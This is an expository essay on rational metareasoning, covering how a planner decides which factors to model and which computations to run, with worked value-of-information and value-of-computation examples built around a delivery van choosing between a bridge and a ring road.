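# Rational metareasoning and the value of information in deciding what a planner models

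## What a planner leaves out, and why that needs a rule

Rational metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to carry out, and when to stop and act, by weighing the benefits of computations against the time and other resources they use. It is relevant to any planner, meaning an agent, human or artificial, that chooses its actions by predicting their consequences. No planner can base its predictions on everything that is true of the world, so it has to work with a simplified version. Theorists in decision analysis, economics, cognitive science and computer science have proposed a rule for how far to simplify, which is that a planner should take something into account only when doing so improves the decision enough to justify the resources required.

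A driver must get to an airport and can either cross a bridge or take a longer road. Whether the bridge is closed is a factor, meaning a feature of the world that a planner may represent or leave out. A planner models a factor by letting its predictions depend on it. Here, the driver would work out what happens on each road if the bridge is open and if it is closed, then weight the two cases by their probability. If the driver leaves the factor out, the plan treats it as having one settled value, in this case "open". A driver who gives the bridge no thought is therefore in effect assuming that it is open, and will be wrong whenever it is closed.

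Including a factor has drawbacks too. The driver may have to listen to a traffic report to find out about the bridge. Even a driver who already has the facts must work out what follows from them. This work can grow very fast because factors combine. One yes-or-no factor gives two cases to think through, two factors give four, and twenty give 1,048,576. Clever methods skip most of the cases, but a planner that keeps adding factors will eventually run out of time.

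In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes imaginary robots that fail in each of these ways. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery sits on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out, which brings out the bomb too because it is on the same wagon. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 finishes proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but it runs out of time while listing thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore.

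R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon but had not done the reasoning that would have connected this fact to its plan. R2D1 had a test for relevance, but applying it to every fact in turn took as long as reasoning about the facts would have.

Dennett used the robots to introduce what researchers call the frame problem. The original version, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, was a technical puzzle about logic. Someone who describes an action in formal logic must state what it changes and also, it seems, everything it leaves alone, such as the fact that painting a cup does not move it. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that takes nearly 100,000 statements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, logicians have more or less solved this version. Philosophers took up a wider version, and they still dispute how an agent can decide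 on the basis of what is relevant without first considering everything that isn't. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who pressed this problem hardest, called it "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

### Counting the cost of thinking

Economists traditionally avoided the question by imagining an agent who knows all the options, foresees all their consequences and can solve any optimization problem. Herbert Simon thought this was a poor model of anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he proposed in 1955 to replace it with a kind of rationality that fits "the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms", and two years later he named the idea bounded rationality. His best-known example is satisficing, in which an agent sets an aspiration level and stops searching at the first option that reaches it. For example, a house-seller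 who accepts the first offer above a price fixed beforehand never has to estimate what later offers might have been.

Satisficing doesn't specify where the aspiration level should come from or how much thought a decision deserves. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, judge that Simon's work on satisficing helped describe how real people and organizations behave but never became a general account of how a limited agent ought to be built. The statistician Leonard Savage met the same problem while defending the theory of expected utility. Someone betting on a remote digit of pi already knows enough to work it out, so following the theory to the letter means computing the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Savage saw that this was absurd, but he suspected that any attempt to build the cost of thinking into the theory would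 end in paradox. He admitted that he could not prove it.

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary rationality, which he called type I, from type II rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted by Russell and Subramanian). He used chess as an example. A chess program chooses its move by looking ahead through possible replies, and each position it examines takes time. Type I rationality concerns only the quality of the move, while type II also requires the program to choose well how to look ahead in the time it has.

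*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) describes a bet that shows how this changes what it is rational to do. Someone sees a number and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A right answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. Suppose that a blind guess would be right half the time and that the person has no computer. Guessing is then worth nothing on average, passing is worth $1, and working out the answer is worth $1,000 minus the cost of the work. Working it out is therefore the best choice if the work costs less than $999. It clearly does for 91, but many sensible people would take the dollar if they had to test a twelve-digit number with pencil and paper. The number either is prime or isn't, so nothing about the world is uncertain, and the only obstacle is the work of finding the answer.

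Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* sets out the traditional view among Bayesians, who treat rational belief as probabilities updated by evidence. On this view, free information can never leave a decision-maker worse off in expectation, and any apparent exception involves learning that is not really free. A planner would therefore have reason to leave something out only if observation or computation were not free.

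### The rule

Good's proposal, applied to planning, becomes a rule for choosing which factors to model. A planner should include a factor if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the resources needed to learn about the factor and compute with it, and should otherwise leave it out.

Whether a planner should consider a factor depends on the factor's importance, meaning how likely it is that taking it into account would change which action is best. It also depends on the stakes, meaning how much utility separates good from bad outcomes of the decision, and on the time and effort needed to consider the factor. Suppose the driver's bridge is closed one day in fifty, and finding it closed on arrival means missing a flight, a loss of $400. Checking the traffic report beforehand takes a minute or two, which the driver values at $1, and leaves time to take the longer road. The check saves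 $400 on one trip in fifty, or $8 a trip on average, which is well above $1. This $8 is the value of information: the expected utility of deciding after learning something, minus that of deciding without it.

The same driver might be going to a lunch where lateness costs only $10. The bridge is as likely to be closed as before, but checking now saves an average of 20 cents, so a driver following the rule will not check. If a phone shows closures at a glance, so that checking costs five cents, the driver will put the bridge back in the model, even for the lunch trip.

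Importance depends on the decision as well as the factor. If the longer road is faster that day anyway, the state of the bridge is unimportant, however likely a closure is, because the driver would take the longer road either way. A planner can leave out many facts, even dramatic ones, for this reason.

The rule can also explain behavior that looks like inertia. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found that when Harvard offered its professors new health plans, older faculty who already had a plan took up the new options much less often than new faculty did. Halpern and Pass point out that someone fairly content with a plan may rationally decide that studying the alternatives isn't worth the effort, while a newcomer who has to choose a plan will study them. Samuelson and Zeckhauser offered this as one of several explanations, so the case does not establish that it is the correct one.

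The rule has two limits. First, estimating a factor's importance itself takes thinking. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021) observe in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* that deciding how to use limited resources is a second decision problem that uses resources too, which threatens a regress. Fodor made a related complaint, that appealing to bounded rationality shows that an agent must stop somewhere but not where. The rule determines where, but only for a planner that can estimate the gains. Second, a planner cannot estimate the value of considering a possibility that has never occurred to it. The economist Hammond (2025) notes in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* that standard theory usually assumes a complete and correct model of the decision, and studies decision-makers whose tree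 of possibilities grows over time in ways they cannot model in full detail.

### Knowing much and using little

A planner's active model is the set of factors it represents while making one decision. Its stored knowledge is everything it has learned and could call up, which can be far larger. Dennett's example is making a midnight snack, which depends on a vast store of dull facts, such as that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives, that a slice of bread is smaller than Mount Everest, and that the turkey travels with the plate. A hungry person walking to the fridge considers almost none of them. Dennett argues that an intelligent agent needs a design that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and works with a well-chosen part of it. He adds that a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff, despite knowing about cliffs and gravity, unless it can find the right piece of knowledge in time.

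A planner can retrieve facts quickly and still leave out relevant ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, a search engine takes a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins. The hard part is knowing that they were worth looking up. So we can't tell much about how much knowledge a person or machine uses in any one decision just by measuring how much they know.

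Ignored facts remain available, though. Dennett would leave the turkey alone if someone told him it was poisoned, and would be startled to find his beer glass glued to the shelf. He takes this as evidence that he is using the information somehow, perhaps through fast, unconscious checks, but he admits that nobody knew how. It is therefore easier to separate the active model from stored knowledge in a theory, where the modeller lists the factors, than in a person.

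### Two ways of being narrow

A model can be "narrow per decision", meaning it contains few factors, or "narrow in domain", meaning its factors all come from one fixed domain. A planner can easily be one without the other. A chess program may account for every piece on the board and long chains of replies, but nothing outside the game can enter its calculations, not even a fire in the building. A person making a snack considers only three or four things, but these might be anything from the state of the fridge to a guest's allergy or a baby asleep next door.

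A puzzle that McCarthy discussed, and that Dennett retells, shows how much a fixed domain simplifies a problem. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and if the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they eat them. McCarthy imagines a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge. Told that there is no bridge, the solver proposes a helicopter, then objects to the official answer because the boat might leak. This is exasperating because the wording of a puzzle is understood to settle what counts, though asking about bridges and leaks would be sensible at a real river. Critics of early AI such as Hubert Dreyfus argued that its successes all came from settings like the puzzle, where programmers knew in advance which facts could matter, whereas people cope with contexts that keep changing.

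### Two expectations

People have used the rule to reach two different conclusions about how a planner's model should change as the planner becomes more capable or its decisions become more important.

On one view, the effort of modeling keeps models small. The best reason to expect this is that a factor is worth modeling only if it could change the choice, and once a few important factors have made one action clearly best, the others are unlikely to change it. Halpern and Pass work through a simple case. An agent has to guess a hidden bit, a 0 or a 1, from a series of signals, each of which is right more often than not and takes a little effort to read. After a certain number of signals, the next one is worth less than the effort of reading it, so the agent ignores the rest, however many there are. Each added factor also multiplies the cases to consider, so a planner that weighs this effort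 seems likely to model only a few factors in each decision, even when it knows a great deal.

The opposing view is that a planner should widen its model whenever the benefit outweighs the resources required. The rule compares these two quantities regardless of subject matter, so it excludes no kind of fact in principle. Fodor held that anything could turn out to be relevant to anything else. If he was right, almost any factor is worth modelling in some circumstances. A factor that would change the best action one time in a million is worth a dollar's attention once more than a million dollars depends on the choice. The agent guessing the hidden bit would read further if signals were easier to obtain or a correct guess earned more. On this view, higher stakes, cheaper computation and a greater range of tasks should all lead to wider models.

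Both arguments rest on the same rule, but they differ on how quickly the gains from considering more factors shrink, and how quickly less effort or higher stakes make up for this. They also don't apply equally to the two kinds of narrowness. Diminishing gains limit how many factors enter a decision, but they don't confine those factors to one domain. A planner could therefore keep its active model small for every decision and still draw on almost anything it knows over many decisions.

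## What a piece of information is worth

To apply the rule, a planner needs to estimate the benefit of considering a factor. This is easiest to calculate when the planner can find out the factor's state before choosing. The engineer Ronald Howard worked out how to do this in 1966. He imagined a company bidding for a contract and asked how much it should pay a clairvoyant to reveal its competitors' lowest bid. The answer depends on how much knowing that bid would raise the company's expected utility.

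Suppose a delivery van takes 40 minutes by a bridge if the bridge is open and 100 if it is closed, because the driver has to turn back. The ring road takes 60 minutes either way. The bridge is closed on one day in five. A driver who cannot find out whether it is open should take the bridge, which averages 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52 minutes. A driver who knows takes the bridge when it is open and the ring road when it is closed, and averages 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44 minutes. Knowing whether the bridge is open therefore saves an average of 8 minutes a trip.

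The saving comes entirely from the closed days, when the informed driver avoids losing 40 minutes. If the bridge is closed on only 1% of days, the average trip takes 40.6 minutes without the information and 40.2 with it, a saving of 0.4 minutes. If a closed bridge means only a short diversion that makes the trip 55 minutes, the information saves nothing, because the bridge route is faster than the ring road either way and the driver would always take it.

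In the original case, the information is worth most when the bridge is closed one day in three. Both routes then average 60 minutes for an uninformed driver, and knowing whether the bridge is open saves more than 13 minutes on average. If closures are more common, the uninformed driver takes the ring road, so the information helps only on days when the bridge is open. Those days become rarer as closures increase, and when the bridge is closed one day in two, the average saving falls to 10 minutes.

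In symbols, the value of learning the state of a factor X is

VoI(X) = Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ E[U(a) | x] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

x is a possible state of X, a is an available action, and U(a) is the utility of taking action a. The first term is the utility of the best action in each state, averaged over the states. The second is the highest average utility that any single action gives. For the van, utility is minutes saved, so the formula gives −44 − (−52) = 8.

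*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the increase in expected utility that information brings from the highest price a person should pay for it. Both measures equal the expected gain in money for someone who is neutral about risk, but they may differ for someone who dislikes risk.

Most information is less reliable than a clairvoyant's. Suppose the radio reports whether the bridge is open, and is right nine times in ten whichever is the case. The formula stays the same, except that the driver now averages over the possible reports y instead of the states x:

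VoI(Y) = Σᵧ P(y) · maxₐ E[U(a) | y] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

The radio reports a closure on 26% of days, correctly on 18% and wrongly on 8%. When it reports a closure, the chance that the bridge is closed is 18/26, or about 69%, so the driver takes the ring road. When it reports that the bridge is open, the chance of a closure is below 3%, and the driver takes the bridge. With the report, the average trip takes 46.4 minutes, so the report is worth 5.6 minutes, while knowing for certain would be worth 8. If closures happened on only 1% of days, an equally accurate report would be worth nothing, because most reported closures would be false alarms and the driver would do better to take the bridge regardless.

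Health economists use the same subtraction to decide which research to fund. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) gives separate formulas for the value of learning everything that is uncertain, of learning one part of it, and of seeing the data from a proposed study. The study's net benefit is the value of its data minus the cost of the study.

### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal planner

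None of the values above is negative, because free information never leaves an ideal agent worse off in expectation. I. J. Good proved this traditional Bayesian view in 1967.

The proof starts from the action that looks best without the information. An agent who receives the information could take that action whatever the result, and would then do exactly as well on average as an agent who never received it. Instead, the informed agent takes whichever action has the highest expected utility after each result. That action must be at least as good as the original one, so the informed agent does at least as well on average. The gain is zero only if the original action remains a best choice after every result that might occur.

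Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's algebra, which reduces to the fact that a sum of maximums is at least as large as the maximum of the sums. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable (2026)* makes the same point geometrically. An action's expected utility, plotted against the probability of a closure, is a straight line. The best available utility follows whichever line is highest, so its curve bends upward. Information raises the probability on some days and lowers it on others without changing its average. Because the curve bends upward, the average of the best utilities at those probabilities is never less than the best utility at the average probability.

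The theorem is about expected value, so even true information can leave someone worse off. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives an example. Someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 units of utility, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7. They would therefore stay in. If they learned that it wasn't raining, they would go out, because the average would rise to 10. They would then be 2 units worse off than if they had stayed in if it is windy, and 6 units better off if it is sunny. If it is raining, they stay in as before. The expected gain from finding out whether it is raining is therefore 4/3 of a unit.

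According to Torsell, Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, Frank Ramsey had left one in an unpublished note, and Savage had proved the theorem in 1954. Ayer's question also covered evidence a person already has. Good replied that consulting one's own records is an observation too, so by the theorem, doing so is worthwhile whenever it takes negligible effort.

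### Where the guarantee fails

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and looks for the reason in the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes, for example, that getting the information doesn't change the situation the agent faces, but it often does when other people are involved.

Suppose a used car is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound one is worth $10,000 to the buyer and $8,000 to the seller. If neither knows which it is, they can trade at $4,500 and both gain, because the car is worth $5,000 on average to the buyer and $4,000 to the seller. If the seller has the car inspected for free and the buyer knows this, the buyer will refuse to pay $4,500, because the seller would accept that price only for a worthless car. The buyer's refusal leaves the seller with a car worth $4,000 on average, $500 worse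 off than without the inspection. A secret inspection would have benefited the seller, who could have kept a sound car and sold a worthless one.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, trace such failures to games in which an agent's actions change the probabilities of the states on which the result depends. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, note that remembering more can also make a player worse off in a two-player game, but never a person deciding alone.

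The guarantee can also fail for a lone planner whose probabilities are imprecise, because the evidence supports a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. One cautious rule for such cases, Γ-maximin, ranks each option by its lowest expected payoff across the range. Pettigrew uses Daniel Ellsberg's famous urn to show how this rule leads people to avoid information. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Suppose one bet pays $90 on black or yellow, and another pays $90 on red or yellow. The first has an expected payoff of $60 whatever the proportion, but the second's could be as low as $30, so the cautious bettor takes the first.

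The bettor might first be able to find out whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets pay. If it isn't, the first bet pays only on black, and for all the bettor knows the urn contains no black balls. The second pays on red, which now has a chance of at least one in three, so the bettor will switch to it. Before hearing the answer, the bettor sees that it would turn a bet worth $60 into one that might be worth only $30, and would pay not to hear it.

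A bettor who could commit beforehand to keeping the first bet would lose nothing. Iskandar's definition of value for imprecise probabilities allows for such a commitment, because it compares the best fixed choice with the best policy for responding to each result, and a policy can always ignore the result. But imprecision can still leave the value of information uncertain. If the evidence shows only that the van's bridge is closed on between 1% and 20% of days, knowing whether it is open could save between 0.4 and 8 minutes on average, and the driver may be unable to tell whether a two-minute check is worthwhile.

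Another of Pettigrew's examples involves a source that gives true answers with overlapping meanings. Someone hides a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. They say "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A gamble pays 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise, so it loses a third of a unit on average. After either reply, a listener who takes the words at face value gives teal a probability of one half and accepts the gamble. Good's proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the possible answers cannot overlap. A listener who knew how the replies were chosen would realize that "teal or ochre" means ochre, and would decline the gamble after hearing it. A planner may therefore need to model the source of information to value it correctly.

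### Facts that are worth something only together

Even an ideal agent deciding alone cannot always value factors one at a time. Suppose two fair coins have been flipped and hidden under cups, and a player can win or lose $1 by betting on whether they match. A player who sees neither coin has an even chance of winning. Seeing only one coin doesn't help, because the other is equally likely to match it or not, so each coin alone is worth $0. A player who sees both always wins, so together they are worth $1. A planner that valued each coin separately and left out anything worthless would leave out both.

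*Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures (2021)* uses a pair of random bits with the same structure to show that a signal can gain value when another is present. Economists call such signals complements. Substitutes are each worth less once the agent has the other. For example, two perfectly accurate traffic reports are each worth 8 minutes to the van driver, but still only 8 together. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert? (2021)* defines substitutes as signals whose added value never rises as the agent learns others. If all of a planner's factors were substitutes in this sense, a factor that was worthless alone would add nothing to any combination.

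Two signals can be substitutes for one decision and complements for another, and *Informational Substitutes (2017)* constructs such a pair. In a similar example, two envelopes each contain the state of the bridge and the result of a different coin toss. The second envelope adds nothing for the van driver, who only needs to know about the bridge, but a player betting on whether the two tosses match needs both envelopes. So a planner can't decide which factors to value together without considering the decision they will inform.

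Evaluating every combination of factors would in principle identify complements, which are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, but the number of combinations doubles with each added factor. A planner that evaluates factors separately keeps the calculation manageable but may miss complements.

### When a little information is worth nothing

The same difficulty can arise with a single factor when the amount the planner can learn about it varies. Suppose the van driver's radio report could have any accuracy from 50%, no better than a coin toss, up to 100%. With closures one day in five, a report that is right less than two-thirds of the time is worthless, because even when it reports a closure, the chance that the bridge is closed stays below one in three and the driver still takes it. Above two-thirds, each extra percentage point of accuracy saves about a quarter of a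 minute.

Two reports that are worthless individually can also be useful together. If two independent reports are each right 60% of the time, neither alone would change the driver's route. But when both indicate a closure, the ring road becomes slightly better, so having both reports saves about 19 seconds a trip on average.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that this pattern arises under fairly mild conditions, and Chade and Schlee (2001) explain how in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. The theorem concerns information that improves gradually from nothing. If the probabilities of the signals change smoothly, and the best response to every signal starts from the choice the agent would have made uninformed, the first small improvement has zero marginal value. This holds for choices an agent can adjust by degrees as well as for a choice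 between two roads. For example, a firm that learns a little about demand will adjust its price a little, but close to the best price a small adjustment makes almost no difference to profit.

Any information that is useful at all under these conditions must therefore bring increasing returns over some range. Nobody would buy a small amount at a constant price per unit, though they might buy a large amount. A planner that looks briefly at a factor, finds no gain and stops may miss the value of a longer look.

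Chade and Schlee also describe how the result can fail, for example when the agent starts out undecided between two actions. If the van's bridge is closed one day in three, the two routes are equally good, and even a report that is right 51% of the time saves about 16 seconds.

The result also depends on how one measures information. Suppose the driver gets a perfect report on 1% of days and none on the rest, instead of a weak report every day. This is also a small amount of information, but it saves 1% of 8 minutes, and doubling the number of perfect reports doubles the saving. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the amount of information by how far it is expected to move the agent's beliefs, and lets the agent receive it in whatever form is most useful for the decision. The first small amount then always has positive value, and further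 amounts never bring increasing returns. When the information comes in the least useful form, the first small amount is almost always worthless. The Radner–Stiglitz result is therefore less of a problem for a planner that can choose what to ask than for one that must take whatever signals arrive.

### Factors that are worthless at any stakes

All these calculations need probabilities and utilities, but a planner can sometimes tell without them that a factor is worthless, by looking at what causes what. A causal influence diagram shows the factors, the decision and the outcomes that matter as points, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from a factor to the decision means that the planner knows the factor's state when choosing. In the van's diagram, the state of the bridge and the choice of route each have an arrow to the travel time.

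Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test for diagrams with one decision. It applies to any factor that the decision doesn't affect:

1. Add an arrow from the factor to the decision, as if the planner could observe the factor.
2. Trace every path from the factor to the outcomes that the decision can influence, following arrows in either direction.
3. Check whether what the planner would otherwise know, including its own choice, blocks every path. If so, the factor has no value.

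A path that follows a chain of causes, or runs through a common cause, is blocked when the planner knows the point in the middle. If two arrows on the path meet at a common effect, the path is blocked unless the planner knows that effect or one of its consequences. Statisticians call points with no open path between them d-separated.

For example, an overturned lorry may have closed the van's bridge. News of the lorry is useful to a driver who doesn't know whether the bridge is open, but not to one who does. If the lorry might also have blocked the ring road, it could affect the travel time in a second way, and the news can be useful even to a driver who knows about the bridge.

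The rule about common effects is less obvious. Suppose a warning light comes on when the bridge closes, but also when its wiring is faulty. The wiring doesn't affect traffic, so learning whether it is faulty doesn't help a driver who can't see the light. It does help a driver who sees the light on, because a fault would make a closure less likely.

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a model that predicts applicants' university grades. In their diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and this affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The test shows that information about the school can improve the model's predictions, but information about gender can't. Once the school is an input, adding race can't improve the predictions either, though they may still vary with race because schools do.

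They also proved that no test that uses only the diagram can do better. A factor that fails is worthless under every set of probabilities and utilities that fits the diagram. A factor that passes has positive value under at least one such set, but may have none under the actual one. For example, each of the matching coins passes, and so does the state of the bridge when a closure means a 55-minute trip, but none of these is worth anything alone in the cases above.

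*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the test to several decisions in a row, as long as the planner remembers its important earlier observations. It removes useless arrows one at a time, because removing one can make another useless. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) covers planners that forget such observations. It proved that parts of a proposed test are necessary, but a complete test was still missing.

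Berker and colleagues calculate the largest factor by which information could multiply a decision-maker's expected payoff, across all possible payoffs that are never negative. This goes further than asking whether the information could ever be useful. For someone deciding whether to buy a car that is equally likely to be good or bad, a perfect inspection can at most double the expected payoff. In general, the calculation is NP-complete, even for a single decision-maker who forgets nothing, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

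Higher stakes alone don't make worthless information valuable. If every minute of the van's delay were a million times as bad, the color of the bridge's paint would still be worth nothing to the driver, since it has no open path to the travel time. The 55-minute closure would remain worthless too, because multiplying every loss by the same amount leaves the bridge the better route in either case. This doesn't refute Fodor's view that anything could turn out to be relevant to anything else, because a factor fails the test only relative to one diagram. A planner that has left out an arrow, such as the one from the lorry to the ring road, may wrongly conclude that a factor is worthless.

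## What a computation is worth

A planner can also improve a decision by working out what follows from facts it already has. Suppose the bridge on the van's route closes to traffic only to let tall ships through, and the driver has a tide table and the harbor's list of ship arrivals. In five minutes, the driver can work out from these whether the bridge will be closed when the van reaches it. This changes the driver's estimate of the chance of closure from 20% to either 0% or 100%.

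Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, describes the result of a computation as internal information, which a planner can value much as Howard valued news from a clairvoyant. The idea is almost as old as Howard's. Hay, Russell and colleagues report in *Selecting Computations* (2012) that James Matheson extended Howard's theory to computation in 1968, and that Good independently did the same for chess programs. In the late 1980s Eric Horvitz, and separately Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, developed it into a theory of how programs should control their own reasoning.

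*Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) divides the value of running a program into the value of the action it leads to and the losses from the reasoning, such as the harm from delay. The value of a computation is the improvement it is expected to make to a decision, minus the expected loss from running it. For the van, knowing whether the bridge is open saves 8 minutes on average and checking takes 5, so the check is worth 3 minutes. If the bridge is closed on only 1% of days, the check saves 0.4 minutes on average and still takes 5, so its value is −4.6 minutes and the driver should set off without checking. With these travel times, the check is worthwhile when the chance of closure is between 12.5% and 75%. Outside that range, the driver is already sure enough of the better route that checking would take more time than it saves on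 average.

The planner's stopping rule is therefore to keep computing as long as some available computation has positive value, and otherwise to act.

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, applied the rule to a program that gives advice in intensive care. A 75-year-old woman suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure and doesn't go on a ventilator, her heart may stop. If she isn't, the ventilator could lead to a long hospital stay and a high risk of pneumonia. The program should recommend the ventilator only if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold. To calculate that probability exactly, the program has to solve 144 smaller problems, which would take nearly half an hour at 12 seconds each. The delay does no harm if she is not in respiratory failure, but if she is, treatment becomes less useful the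 longer it is delayed.

While it runs, the program keeps an upper and a lower bound on the final probability. In a typical case, the gap between them halved about every 36 seconds. Once both bounds are on the same side of the threshold, a more precise figure can't change the recommendation. Horvitz and colleagues found that, long before finishing its calculation, the program could get a large fraction of the benefit it would have gotten from completing it instantly. Computer scientists had usually judged methods by how long they take to finish, as if an unfinished result were worthless. Horvitz argued for methods whose answers improve steadily, so that a program that has to stop early still has an answer it can use.

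To value a computation, a planner has to be uncertain about what its own reasoning will conclude. Standard probability theory does not easily accommodate this uncertainty, as Savage's digit of pi shows. The intensive-care program handles it by assigning probabilities to the figure it would reach if it finished, based on how quickly the bounds had narrowed in trial calculations. This makes the problem tractable, but the quality of the answer depends on those probabilities. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, notes that a planner with a poor model of its own computations may rank them wrongly.

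Ranking computations by how much uncertainty they remove is a shortcut that can favor a computation worth much less than another. Suppose a planner has to guess the answers to two questions and has time to work out only one. One question is a toss-up, and a wrong guess costs a cent. The other has an answer that is 90% likely, and a wrong guess costs a dollar. Working out the toss-up removes about twice as much uncertainty, by the usual measure, but saves only half a cent on average, while working out the other saves ten cents. Tuisov proves with an example of this kind that the most informative computation can be worth an arbitrarily small fraction of what the most valuable one is worth. Skipping a computation that yields almost no information is less of a danger, because it can't by itself improve the decision much if there is a limit to how bad the outcome can be.

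### Thinking as a series of choices

Most thinking takes more than one step, and the result of each step affects whether the next is worthwhile. Hay and colleagues therefore treat the choice of what to think about as a Markov decision process, which is the standard model of a series of choices that each bring a reward or a cost and lead, perhaps by chance, to a new state. Their version is called a metalevel decision process, and it has these parts:

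- The states are the planner's possible beliefs.
- The actions are the computations it could carry out next, plus "stop".
- A computation leads to a new belief, and the planner's current belief determines how likely each result is.
- Each computation has a reward of minus its cost. When the planner stops, it takes the action that looks best and receives that action's expected utility.

Suppose the driver's check has two steps, each taking two and a half minutes. The driver first works out the tide, because tall ships can reach the bridge only at high tide. The tide is high at the time of crossing on four days in five. The driver can then use the list of arrivals to work out whether a ship will be passing, which happens on a quarter of high-tide days. The bridge is therefore closed one day in five, as before. The table gives average times in minutes from that point on.

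| What the driver has worked out | Chance of closure | Time if leaving now | Time if computing further | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 52 | 48.5 | Work out the tide |
| The tide is high | 25% | 55 | 47.5 | Check for ships |
| The tide is low | 0% | 40 | – | Take the bridge |
| A ship is passing | 100% | 60 | – | Take the ring road |
| No ship is passing | 0% | 40 | – | Take the bridge |

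The table can be filled in by working backwards. A driver who knows that the tide is high could leave at once by the bridge, which takes 55 minutes on average. Checking for ships takes 2.5 minutes and leads to a 40-minute trip three times in four and a 60-minute trip otherwise, for an average of 47.5 minutes including the check, so the driver should check. Working out the tide, the first step, also takes 2.5 minutes. It leads to an average of 47.5 minutes on high-tide days and 40 on the rest, or 48.5 overall including the time spent on this step. Leaving immediately takes 52 minutes on average, so working out the tide has a value of 3.5 minutes. This is half a minute more than the value of the whole five-minute check, because on low-tide days the driver can skip the second step.

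In symbols, the value V of being in a belief state b is the better of stopping and continuing:

V(b) = max { maxₐ E[U(a) | b], max_c ( E[V(b′)] − cost(c) ) }

Here c is a computation and b′ is the belief it leads to. The value of the computation is what the planner gains by carrying it out and then continuing in the best way, compared with acting at once:

VOC(c) = E[V(b′)] − cost(c) − maxₐ E[U(a) | b]

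Hay and colleagues proved that if every computation has the same cost, the expected number of computations an ideal planner performs is at most the value of perfect information divided by that cost. For the van, this limit is 8 divided by 2.5, or 3.2 computations.

That limit applies only to the average. Suppose a planner can choose an option that succeeds half the time, or one whose success rate is equally likely to be one-third or two-thirds. It can simulate the uncertain option, and each simulation shows a success or a failure. Whenever successes and failures are equal in number, the planner has the same belief it started with. If another simulation was worthwhile at the beginning, it is worthwhile again, however many the planner has already run. An ideal planner may therefore occasionally use more computation on a decision than the decision was worth, although very long runs of simulations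 are exponentially unlikely.

The best option to think about can also depend on another option whose value is already known. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one option is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and another is worth either 0.25 or 1.75. Finding out the value of either costs 0.2. If the only other option is very poor, the planner should examine the first, because it will choose the second unless the first turns out to be worth 1.5. But if a third option is known to be worth exactly 1, the planner should start with the second, because it would now reject that option if it turned out to be worth 0.25. A planner therefore can't give each option a fixed score and always examine the one with the highest score, because adding an alternative can reverse the order.

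### Looking only one step ahead

Working backwards is easy with five belief states, but larger problems can have far too many. Russell and Wefald's usual shortcut was to value each computation as if the planner would have to act straight after it. This gives the myopic, or one-step, value of computation:

VOC₁(c) = E[ maxₐ E[U(a) | b′] ] − cost(c) − maxₐ E[U(a) | b]

Like the value of free information, this value is never negative before subtracting a penalty for the resources the computation uses. It is also much easier to calculate than the full value because it doesn't require predicting later computations.

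The shortcut fails for the van. After working out only the tide, the driver would take the bridge whatever the result, because even at high tide it averages 55 minutes against the ring road's 60. The first step therefore saves nothing and has a one-step value of −2.5. A myopic driver leaves at once and loses the 3.5 minutes that the two steps would have saved on average. If told that the tide was high, the same driver would check for ships, because that step then has a one-step value of 7.5.

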